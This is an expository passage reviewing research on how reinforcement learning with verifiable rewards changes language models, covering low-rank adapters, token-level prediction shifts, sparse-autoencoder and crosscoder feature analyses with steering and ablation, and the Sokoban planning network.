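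*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared training adapters of different ranks with training all the weights. On mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers, even rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full training. For Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million weights, or 0.04% as many as the model. The best learning rate for adapters was about ten times that for full training. Adapters placed only in the attention layers (the parts that move information between tokens) did worse. In supervised fine-tuning, however, low-rank adapters fell behind on larger datasets.

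Thinking Machines had expected this difference because a checked reward carries little information. The run on MATH used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. Three million numbers are more than enough to store that. The company predicts an adapter could also reproduce R1-Zero's results, but it hasn't tested this.

Low-rank training is also cheap. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used it in *Tina* on a model with 1.5 billion weights, which then scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME. Training and evaluating it cost $9.

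Rank-1 adapters can work even though ordinary training produces changes of nearly full rank. Rank counts every independent direction in a change, however weak, so thousands of tiny, scattered changes will almost always produce a high rank. An update's high rank therefore doesn't show that all those directions are necessary.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of trained parameters much further. Its method, TinyLoRA, takes the strongest directions of each weight matrix and defines a few fixed, random ways of recombining them. Training adjusts only how much of each recombination to add, and many matrices can share the same trained numbers. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%.

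Part of that gain may depend on how the test was run. In the same paper's main comparison, the baseline comes from another study and starts at 88.2%, and 13 numbers raise it to only 91.8%. Harder problems leave more room for improvement. Average scores over six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, were:

| Numbers trained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
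| 13 | 50.1 | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

For the general-purpose model, training 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the full gain, and training 196 gave 87%. The mathematics model had more to gain and needed larger updates. Training 196 numbers gave it 29% of the full gain, and even training 100,352 gave only 80%. Llama models also needed more trained numbers than Qwen models. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would make its results easier to bring out with a small adjustment.

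The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, about as much as the text "show your working carefully", which is too little to hold a method for solving word problems. The frozen weights must already contain nearly everything needed to solve the problems, and the 13 numbers make the model use it more often. A short instruction can have a similar effect. Telling Qwen2.5-Math-7B to use Python, for example, raised its score by 15 points.

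The run on GSM8K made about 90,000 attempts, so the reward could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. Since 26 bytes store only 208 bits, most of the rewards must have been redundant. SFT did much worse with so few trained numbers, reaching 83% with 13 and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues argue that imitation makes the model learn every detail of the example answers, including wording that doesn't affect whether they are correct. With rewards, the effects of such details tend to cancel out over many attempts. The examples in this comparison were not the model's own answers, and the gap might be smaller if they had been.

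TinyLoRA also limits what one can conclude from the three-gate theory, because all of its changes lie within the strongest directions of each matrix, which ordinary RLVR seems to avoid. Zhu and colleagues found that PiSSA, another adapter aimed at those directions, did no better than LoRA and often collapsed at high learning rates. Together these results suggest that ordinary training usually avoids the strongest directions, but a model can improve without avoiding them.

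### Most predictions barely change

Weights affect users only through the model's predictions, and models with similar weights can make different predictions. Meng and colleagues compared the predictions of Qwen2.5-32B with those of two models trained from it, the DAPO team's model and a GRPO model called SimpleRL. They had each trained model write answers to AIME problems, ran both that model and Qwen2.5-32B on the resulting text, and compared the two models' probabilities for the next token at every position.

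Meng and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and at most ln 2, or 0.69. It is the mean of the two distributions' KL divergences from their average. If the starting model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40% and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.06. If the trained model instead gives them 10% and 90%, it is 0.15. They counted anything above 0.1 as a large change.

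The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. DAPO has no KL penalty and a higher upper clipping limit, so it restricts changes to the model less. Many tokens, such as the next digit when copying a number, are so predictable that almost any two competent models would agree on them. But predictable text can't fully explain the result, because the same starting model changed at far more positions after SFT on answers from DeepSeek-R1.

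The largest changes tended to come near the start of an answer, where the model chooses an approach, with a smaller rise near the end. Words that connect or direct the reasoning changed more often than digits and mathematical symbols. However, the word alone is a poor predictor of how large the change will be. "The" was among the most common tokens at positions with large changes, but most instances of it hardly changed.

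Even where the two models' predictions differed greatly, training mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the starting model. At these positions, the trained model's most likely token was among the starting model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. The starting model had given that token a probability below 0.01 in about 5% of cases for DAPO and almost none for SimpleRL.

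Those rare cases may matter out of proportion to their number, because a solution that needed several such tokens would almost never appear in the starting model's attempts. The starting model might still solve the problem another way, so these figures alone can't show whether training made any new problems solvable.

*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning mainly changes a small set of critical tokens. In their experiments, the success rate of each reasoning pattern stayed fairly stable during training, and the model improved mostly by using the successful patterns more often.

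### Swapping a few tokens between models

Meng and colleagues tested whether a small set of changed tokens was responsible for the improvement or was a side effect. They generated each answer with the starting model by default, but compared its next-token probabilities with the trained model's at every position. If the divergence exceeded a threshold, they sampled that token from the trained model instead. After a set number of these interventions, they used only the starting model for the rest of the answer. They also ran the experiment in reverse, inserting the starting model's tokens into the trained model's answers.

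The table shows how many replacements per answer it took to reach the other model's accuracy. It leaves out cases where both models chose the same token.

| Test and trained model | Who writes by default | Tokens replaced | Share of answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Starting model | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% → over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Trained model | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
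| AIME 2024, DAPO | Starting model | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% → over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Trained model | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Starting model | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% → over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Trained model | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% → under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Starting model | 230 | 6.5% | 5% → over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Trained model | 181 | 9.9% | 32% → under 4.5% |

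Replacing tokens at random positions barely improved accuracy, so the choice of positions matters. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of replacements grew, which suggests that the gain is spread over many tokens rather than concentrated in one.

This is stronger evidence than the divergence measurements alone, because the experimenters changed the tokens and accuracy changed as a result. But the trained model's skill involves more than the 38 tokens. The model had to process the text at every position to determine where to intervene and which token to insert. Nobody could have listed the tokens in advance, because the model could respond to whatever the starting model had just written.

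The tokens inserted from the starting model mostly looked reasonable, but they led to wrong answers. To see how this can happen, suppose a solution requires 30 decisions, and a mistake at any of them ruins it. A model that chooses well 92% of the time at each decision solves about 8% of problems (0.92³⁰), while one that chooses well 97% of the time solves about 40%. The five-point difference is hard to see in any single prediction, but it makes the model about five times as likely to solve a problem.

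### Uncertain tokens

Training might mostly affect decisions that the starting model was unsure about. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), Wang, Yu and colleagues argue that a minority of high-entropy tokens account for much of the gain from RLVR. Their method updates the model using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy.

Meng and colleagues' measurements partly agree. The starting model was already confident at most positions where the predictions barely changed, and SimpleRL's large changes were concentrated where that model was uncertain. But DAPO also overturned some confident predictions. The upper clipping limit seems to be one reason. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two different limits, the higher one led to more large changes at positions where the starting model was confident.

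The team also tried an 80/20 version of training on that model, which leaves out 80% of the tokens. It averaged 41.7% on three sets of competition problems, compared with 42.5% for ordinary DAPO. The ordinary result varied by about 1.4 points between runs, so the gap is too small to be a real difference. This suggests that the omitted tokens add little to the training signal for this model, and that leaving them out brings no benefit.

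Giving extra weight to the tokens whose predictions were changing most raised the average to 45.1%, and giving it to those whose predictions were changing least raised it to 44.9%. Meng and colleagues take the first result as evidence that the tokens changing most are important, but because the two results are so similar, the experiment can't show that one group matters more than the other.

### Small changes can be hard to understand

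A small change to the weights can still be hard to understand. The 14% of R1-Zero's weights that visibly changed amount to about 94 billion numbers, spread through every layer. TinyLoRA changes the model with only 13 numbers, but reading them doesn't explain how the model solves a problem, because each number adjusts many matrices at once and its effect depends on the billions of frozen weights around it. Similarly, replacing "<" with ">" in a computer program changes only one character but can reverse what the program does, and predicting the result requires understanding the program.

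A compact update makes some experiments easier. A developer can switch an adapter off, scale it up or down, or apply it to one layer at a time, and see how the model's behaviour changes. This can narrow down which part of the update matters before anyone looks at the model's internal features.

The average change in predictions can also be small when the changes on particular text are large. If training completely changed a model's predictions on one prompt in 10,000 and left the rest alone, the average divergence would rise by at most 0.00007. The measurements in *Sparse but Critical* come mostly from mathematics problems, with some graduate-level science questions, so they don't show whether the same training changed how the model responds to a request for medical advice or an instruction to delete files. Running both models on those kinds of text takes little extra work, and the positions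 where their predictions differ most are a good place to start looking for the cause.

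## Finding which internal features changed and whether they do the work

Running the model on the same text before and after training shows where its predictions differ, but not why. The cause lies in the activations, where single neurons rarely have one clear meaning. Researchers therefore rewrite the activations as features, compare the features before and after training, and add or remove the ones that changed to see whether the model behaves differently.

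### Splitting activations into features

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mentioned earlier do this for one layer's activations at a time. *SAEPO* (2026), which uses such features to divide credit among tokens during reinforcement learning, gives the standard equations:

f = σ(W_enc (x − b)),

x̂ = W_dec f + b.

Here x is the list of d activations, b is an offset, and f holds one number for each of the n features in the dictionary, where n is usually much larger than d. The function σ sets most of those numbers to zero, for example by removing every negative value. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so x̂ rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active features. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise

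‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of features.

The earlier colour example, in which red, green and blue were three arrows at equal angles in a space of two neurons, shows why the second term matters. Half red plus half green puts the neurons at (0.25, 0.43), and so does full red plus full green plus half blue, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Both mixtures rebuild the activations perfectly, but the feature values add up to 1 in the first and 2.5 in the second, so the penalty favours the first. If real colours usually contained all three primaries, the penalty would favour the wrong mixture.

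Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest feature values. Du and colleagues, who ran the resampling test described earlier, trained such an SAE on a model with 1,536 activations per token, using a dictionary of 12,288 features with 32 active at a time. To label a feature, a researcher reads the passages on which it is most active and guesses what they have in common.

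### Comparing features across models

An SAE trained on the starting model is hard to compare with one trained on the trained model. Each SAE's features are in an arbitrary order, so feature 500 in one doesn't correspond to feature 500 in the other. Matching features by direction helps only partly, because two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random weights. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which only about 30% of features matched between large SAEs. A difference between the two SAEs may therefore not come from reinforcement learning.

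Du's team solved this with a method called Fixed-SAE Track. They trained one SAE on activations pooled from the starting model and all the saved checkpoints, then froze it and ran every checkpoint's activations through it. A feature's drift is its average activation at the end of training minus its average at the start. The method assumes that a direction means the same thing in every checkpoint. This assumption is plausible within one RLVR run, which changes the weights only slightly, but it would fail for two unrelated models.

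A crosscoder doesn't need this assumption. It reads the activations of two models on the same token, computes one set of feature values, and gives each feature a separate direction in each model:

f = ReLU(W_enc⁽¹⁾ a⁽¹⁾ + W_enc⁽²⁾ a⁽²⁾ + b),

â⁽ⁱ⁾ = W_dec⁽ⁱ⁾ f + b⁽ⁱ⁾.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and i is 1 or 2 depending on the model. The lengths of a feature's two directions show which model it belongs to. If the length is 0.9 in the trained model and 0.1 in the starting model, the trained model's share is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. A share of 0.5 means both models have the feature equally, and a share near 1 means only the trained model has it.

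### Steering and ablation

A feature that became more active during training may have caused the improvement, or it may only have accompanied it. Steering adds the directions of chosen features to the starting model's activations:

x′ = x + α Σ d_f,

where d_f is the direction of feature f and α sets the strength. If the starting model then behaves like the trained one, the features are sufficient for the change. Ablation subtracts the features' contribution from the trained model's activations. If the improvement disappears, the features are necessary.

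Both tests need controls. A large enough change to a model's activations in almost any direction damages the model, so an ablation is weak evidence that a feature matters unless removing other features of similar size does less harm. A feature can also be necessary without being new. For example, removing the features a model uses to read digits would ruin its arithmetic both before and after training.

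### Mostly formatting after a short run

Du's team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO for 600 steps, rewarding answers only if they were correct and inside a box or an answer tag. The analysis focused on layer 27 of 28, where only about ten features changed substantially. Those that respond to arithmetic operators, LaTeX markers, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of new steps became more active, while those that respond to connecting prose and to the things and units named in the problem became less active. Changes were much smaller in earlier layers. About 86% of the total increase came in the first 50 steps.

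Three other training setups, including REINFORCE (the plain policy gradient), gave related results, with an average correlation of 0.42 between the features' drifts. GRPO and REINFORCE agreed more on which features to suppress than on which to amplify. In a version of the model pretrained for mathematics, the suppressed features included malformed characters, stray Chinese text and runs of blank lines, so some of the improvement may come from lapsing into such output less often. Putting worked examples in the prompt shifted the features in a partly similar way (correlation 0.46).

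The team then steered the starting model with the amplified features. The scores in per cent were:

| Model | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any format | Any answer in the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Steered, strength 5 | 7.5 | 25.0 | 31.7 |
| Steered, strength 10 | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| Steered, strength 15 | 11.7 | 20.0 | 46.7 |
| Steered, strength 20 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
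| After reinforcement learning | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

At strength 10, the steered model matched the trained one, and steering in random directions produced no such peak. Most of the gain from this run came from formatting. If the starting model had kept its 27.5% accuracy and put 53.3% of its answers in the wrapper, it would have scored about 14.7% on the strict measure, close to the trained model's 17.5%. In one example, the starting model got the correct answer, 7, but left out the tag, while the trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and added it.

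The same team had earlier concluded that steering was useless or harmful. In that analysis, they had measured only how many answers were correct regardless of format, a number that steering barely changes, and had pushed the activations too hard.

### What "around 80%" measures

According to the paper's abstract, steering recovers around 80% of the performance gain from reinforcement learning. Neither the main text nor the appendix shows how this figure was calculated, and it doesn't match the steering results. On the strict measure, steering added 14.2 points and training added 12.5, so steering recovered about 113% of the gain. For answers in the wrapper, the share is 115%. For answers correct in any format, it is about 175%, but steering gained only roughly seven problems out of 120 and training roughly four, which could easily be chance. The team also picked the best of four steering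 strengths on the same test, which favours steering slightly.

The data support the narrower claim that steering a few features reproduced the formatting gain from a short training run. They don't show that steering reproduced 80% of an improvement in mathematics, because the run produced no clear improvement there.

The longer run described earlier did gain about 11 points, counting correct answers in any format. The short run had levelled off because its schedule reduced the learning rate, so the team continued training at a constant rate. By the end, 98.3% of answers were in the wrapper. The paper reports no attempt to reproduce this larger gain by steering, so it is unknown whether the same few features could account for it.

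### Arithmetic features that steering can't supply

Du's team also looked for features involved in the calculations themselves. These features had to meet four conditions, including high activity in the starting model's rare correct solutions and a stronger response to hard mathematics than to trivial prompts. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than a percentage point, and removing an equal number of random features had almost no effect. Scores on general knowledge and logic tests also barely changed. Without the calculation features, the model still wrote orderly steps but got the numbers wrong.

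The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The loss on GSM8K was 30 to 37 points in other tests in the same paper, perhaps because the evaluation settings differed.

Adding these features to the starting model reproduced little of the improvement from training. The best attempt, which held the features at a fixed level, gained about 6 points, compared with about 34 from training. One reason may be that arithmetic needs activations that change at each step with the numbers involved, and a fixed addition can't change with them. In the trained model these features stayed active throughout a solution, while in the starting model they faded. The team concludes that the features are part of a computation the model has to sustain, which a fixed direction can't replace. A formatting habit is easier to add because the same change, making a tag more likely, is useful on every problem.

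These features also helped to interpret a run that seemed to have gone wrong. Responses to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9, leaving only an answer in a tag, while the reward stayed high. But the model still wrote solutions of normal length for new problems, and the arithmetic features remained stable. Someone who checked only the training problems might have concluded that the model had lost its ability to reason.

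### Features that carry over between tasks

Models trained only on mathematics sometimes improve in other subjects. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for features that could explain this. They trained two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, one using GRPO with a reward for correct answers and the other using SFT on correct solutions written by a larger model. They trained crosscoders on the middle layer of each model.

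Most features were about equally strong before and after either kind of training. SFT added many new features and removed some old ones, while reinforcement learning did much less of both. A crosscoder that covered the starting model and both trained versions showed the same pattern. But SFT used a learning rate 50 times as high, and the solutions it trained on came from another model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a reward.

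The team also reports that features specific to SFT settled early, while those specific to reinforcement learning kept changing until near the end. This evidence is weaker because each checkpoint had its own crosscoder and, as the team points out, features from separately trained crosscoders don't correspond. Few features differed much after reinforcement learning, so small errors could also have changed the order of the ranking.

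The scores on five multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, in per cent, were:

| Test | Qwen3-4B: start | SFT | RL | Qwen2.5-7B: start | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| HeadQA | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |
| SciQ | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
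| ARC-Challenge | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

For each test, Shi and colleagues took the questions the starting model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right. They measured which features were more active in the reinforcement-learning model at the final token, and kept those that stood out on all five tests. This left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one.

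Setting these features to zero made the trained models miss 14 to 46% of the selected questions. Setting them to a high fixed value made the starting models answer 13 to 56% correctly. The effects extended to LogiQA and PIQA, two tests that the team hadn't used to choose the features. On these tests, zeroing the features made the trained models miss 12 to 25% of the questions, and amplifying them made the starting models answer another 23 to 33% correctly.

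These figures are hard to interpret because the team selected only questions that the starting model got wrong and the trained model got right. Any disturbance could therefore only raise the starting model's score and lower the trained model's. A starting model that switched to guessing would get a quarter of the four-option questions right and half of the two-option questions on PIQA. The gains on PIQA (28 and 33%) are below what guessing would give, but the 56% gain on SciQ, which has four options, is well above it. The paper reports neither a comparison with random features nor the number of previously correct answers that amplification turned wrong.

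### Whether answer format explains the gain

CommonsenseQA has five options, so random guessing scores 20%, and Qwen3-4B-Base scored almost exactly that. The older Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% without extra training, so the smaller Qwen3-4B probably had some of the relevant knowledge too but failed to express it in the form the test required. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen3-4B gained 30 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.5, as we would expect if training fixed a problem with answering that only Qwen3-4B had. On the other four tests, the two models gained an average of about 4 points.

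The same features could also have appeared on every test because the tests share a format. All seven are multiple choice, and the team measured the features just before the answer. A feature that helps a model pick an option would therefore look like one that helps it reason in general. The paper doesn't describe what text activates the 50 features, so its results don't show which kind they are.

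A fairer comparison would give the starting model worked multiple-choice examples first. In Du's experiments, worked examples alone brought a starting model almost level with the trained one on GSM8K. If the same happened on CommonsenseQA, most of the gain there, which was the largest, would not be due to better reasoning.

### Knowing how and learning when

If the starting model already has most of the necessary skills, adding a few directions to its activations at the right moments should make it perform like the trained one. Venhoff and colleagues tested this on nine pairs of models. They first averaged the trained model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning, then trained an SAE with only 5 to 15 features on these averages. Each feature stood for a type of step, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. With so few features, the dictionary was stable. In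 a test on one model, 93% of the features matched between SAEs trained from different random starts.

For each type of step, the team then found a direction that pushed the starting model toward the trained model's choice of token. The resulting hybrid worked as follows:

1. The starting model wrote the answer, while the trained model read the same text.
2. Wherever both predicted the same next token, the hybrid used it.
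3. Where they disagreed, the SAE identified the type of step from the trained model's activations, and the hybrid added the matching direction to the starting model. A small network set the strength.

The table shows how much of the difference between the starting and trained models the hybrid recovered. The first four models were trained only with reinforcement learning, R1-Distill-32B only with SFT on another model's reasoning, and QwQ-32B with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

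| Trained model | MATH-500: start | Hybrid | Trained | Recovered | GSM8K: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% | 83% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% | 71% |
| ORZ-7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% | 88% |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 94% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 29% |

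Averaged over these two tests and a third set of mathematics problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning while steering only 5 to 12% of tokens. The paper gives 11% for SFT, which seems to include QwQ-32B. The four models with SFT alone average about 8.5%. The comparison at 32 billion weights is the cleanest because all three models began from Qwen2.5-32B and reached similar accuracy.

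Formatting probably explains little of this, because a language model graded the answers and its grades closely matched those of human graders. The controls also support the method. When the team chose the type of step at random, the hybrid recovered only 20 to 28% of the gain, and with random directions it did worse than the starting model.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has. But the starting model in their hybrid still needs the trained model to read every token and indicate where to intervene, much as in the earlier experiments that swapped tokens between models. The hybrid also recovered only about half of the gain on the harder problems for the two larger models. The rest of the gain could come from new skills, or from existing skills that the directions are too crude to bring out. The team acknowledges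 the same uncertainty about the low figures for SFT.

The result for QwQ-32B matters most in practice, because most developers use SFT before reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a developer would have to build the hybrid from the model saved just before reinforcement learning began.

### Stronger and more varied connections

Feature studies look at one layer at a time. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, instead measured the connections between layers. Every block in a language model reads the sum of the outputs of the blocks before it. The importance of a connection is how much the loss would change if one removed an earlier block's output O from a later block's input H. Testing each connection separately would take too long, so the team estimated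 them all at once from the gradient:

ΔL ≈ −∇_H L · O.

The team compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion weights, before and after further training. Two pairs used GRPO, one used PPO, and one used direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers that the developer collects in advance or refreshes only occasionally. On GSM8K, using the longest excerpts measured for each pair, average connection strength rose by 13 to 20% after GRPO or PPO and fell by about 1% after DPO. After GRPO and PPO, the strengths also varied more and were less dominated by a few extreme values. DPO reduced the extremes too, but its effect on variety was inconsistent. There were several exceptions for GRPO and PPO on the shortest excerpts.

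Zhang and colleagues suggest that generating new answers during training makes models use more of their internal pathways. But the contrast with DPO rests on a single pair of models. In that pair, accuracy on the MATH problems rose from 75.7% to 82.6% without any clear increase in connection strength, so a model can get better at mathematics without this change. The team also took measurements only on questions that both models in a pair answered correctly, which excludes the problems that a model could solve only after training.

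To test whether the changes cause the improvement, the team trained a smaller model at two sampling temperatures, which control how random its answers are. The lower temperature led to a larger increase in connection strength and a final accuracy of 51.2%, compared with 36.5% at the higher temperature. But temperature changes which answers the model learns from, which could affect accuracy and connections independently. A direct test would have to change the connections themselves.

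### How far the findings agree

Both studies that compared reinforcement learning with SFT found that reinforcement learning relied more on what the starting model already had. This fits with reinforcement learning's smaller changes to weights and predictions, although different learning rates and unfamiliar text may explain part of the difference.

Training can change a few features strongly and many others slightly, so the studies may not conflict over how concentrated the change is. Du's team found about ten strongly changed features near the output, but the overlap between the sets of active features before and after training fell to 72%, so there were many smaller changes too. Zhang's team found stronger connections across the whole model. Shi's team looked only at a middle layer, where the late formatting features might not show up.

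None of this shows whether reinforcement learning can create an entirely new feature. Du's paper describes a synthetic benchmark for testing this, with target features known in advance, but reports no results from it.

### What the tools can miss

Du's dictionary left 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained before training and 54% afterwards. A change in the unexplained part wouldn't appear in any list of features. The team also built the dictionary from activations at the last token of each prompt, but used it to interpret and steer the text that followed.

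Rebuilding activations from features can itself change what a model does. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) studied a model with 3 billion weights that had learned to call software tools through reinforcement learning. They trained 48 crosscoders and replaced the model's activations with each crosscoder's reconstruction of them. On average, the model's rate of choosing the right tool rose from 19% to 50%. A perfect reconstruction would have left the rate unchanged. The team suggests that it rose because the crosscoders filtered out noise.

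The number of features that seem responsible for a behaviour also depends on the dictionary. Shportko and colleagues used a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model. Steering one of the trained model's reserved features improved that model's tool choice by 65 points on 40 prompts. An ordinary crosscoder reached a similar peak of 70 points, but needed 33 features. Whether a single feature appears to control tool use therefore depends partly on the crosscoder. Du's team saw a related effect when it compared five types of SAE. In all five, formatting features rose and content features fell, but the individual features matched poorly between the sparse and dense types.

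Feature labels can also be wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested features that were more active on reasoning than on other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few associated words into text without reasoning activated 45 to 90% of these features. Other text without reasoning activated the remaining features, while some paraphrases of real reasoning did not. A feature labelled "checking the result" may therefore detect only words like "wait".

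Comparing successful and failed rollouts has a similar weakness. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) used rewards to choose the activations for training an SAE, and found features that distinguished the two groups. As the title suggests, these features may track whether a solution is complete. A rollout that stops before giving an answer gets no reward, so a feature that detects finished answers would predict the reward without measuring the quality of the reasoning.

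Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 billion weights or fewer. Du's team also saw formatting features rise in models with 3 and 7 billion weights, but its ablations in those models were inconclusive. Almost all the text came from mathematics, multiple-choice tests or tool use. A developer worried about some other behaviour would need to include examples of it when training the SAE. Even then, a feature active on one token in a million contributes so little to the reconstruction error that the SAE may never learn it.

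## Cases in which a mechanism built by reward has been traced

To explain how a network gets from a problem to an answer, researchers have to work out how each part affects the next, not just list the features that training changed. They have come closest in small networks with a single task, and the most detailed example is a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### The Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an 8-by-8 area. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

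The network's design, Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), comes from a 2019 paper by Guez and colleagues. It has no built-in search program or model of what each move does. Each of its three layers stores 32 grids of numbers, called channels, which have the same layout as the board and persist from one move to the next. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times. Each run is called a tick.

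DRC networks behave as if they plan. For example, they solve more levels when they are made to wait a few steps before moving. But a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so two teams looked inside the networks. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC network for 250 million moves and searched its activations for plans. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out how the weights of a similar network, trained for 2 billion moves, build those plans.

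Both networks started from random weights. The second earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing a level, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. These rewards are more detailed than a single mark for a correct answer, but they don't specify how to find a route either.

### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues would call the network a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They guessed that it would store a plan square by square, and gave every square two labels: the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct labels depend on what the network does later, so reading them from its activations means predicting its behaviour.

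The team read the labels with linear probes, which are very simple classifiers. A probe gives each label k the score

s_k = w_k · g,

where g is the 32 activations that a layer stores at one square and w_k is a list of 32 learned weights. The label with the highest score wins. Five labels need only 160 weights, and the probe sees only one square, so it can't work out a route by itself. If it predicts well, the network must already have stored the information there. These probes did far better than probes that read the board directly. Including the eight neighbouring squares helped little, which suggests that the network stores each part of a plan at the square it concerns.

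The team applied the probes after every tick to get a series of maps of arrows. Chains of arrows grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. On some levels, the first map showed a blocked direct route, which was replaced in later maps by a longer one that worked. When the team made the network wait for five steps, or 15 extra ticks, the arrows matched its later moves more and more closely.

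### Changing the plan

To find out whether the network uses these plans, the team built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. The team steered it toward the long one by adding the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An attempt counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels in which the player had a choice of routes and 200 in which a box did. The success rates in per cent, with random vectors of similar size as a control, were:

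| Layer changed | Player's route: probe vectors | Random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors often worked because a strong enough disturbance on the short route can divert the player. Their results varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 30 points for the player's route in every layer. The probe vectors worked much more reliably, and in examples the team examined, the decoded plan also switched to the long route. This is good evidence that the network acts on its plans.

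The team also saved the network every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. The better the probes could read the plans in a saved version, the more extra levels that version solved when it had time to wait.

### How the weights build a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues found that their network's plans can be read without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found a meaning for 75 of them. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means the network's plan includes pushing a box right from that square. They classed 59 channels as path channels, which hold the routes of the boxes and the player. Of the other 37, some hold information such as the target positions or the next move, and the rest have no clear meaning.

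To test this division, the team erased the memory of chosen channels before each move, so that those channels could use only the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

Editing the channels directly also controlled the network better than using the probe vectors did. Edits to the channels for the player's movement changed the next move as intended in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for probe vectors. For box movements, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%. The team attributes the difference to probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A direction can therefore predict behaviour well without exactly matching the one the network uses.

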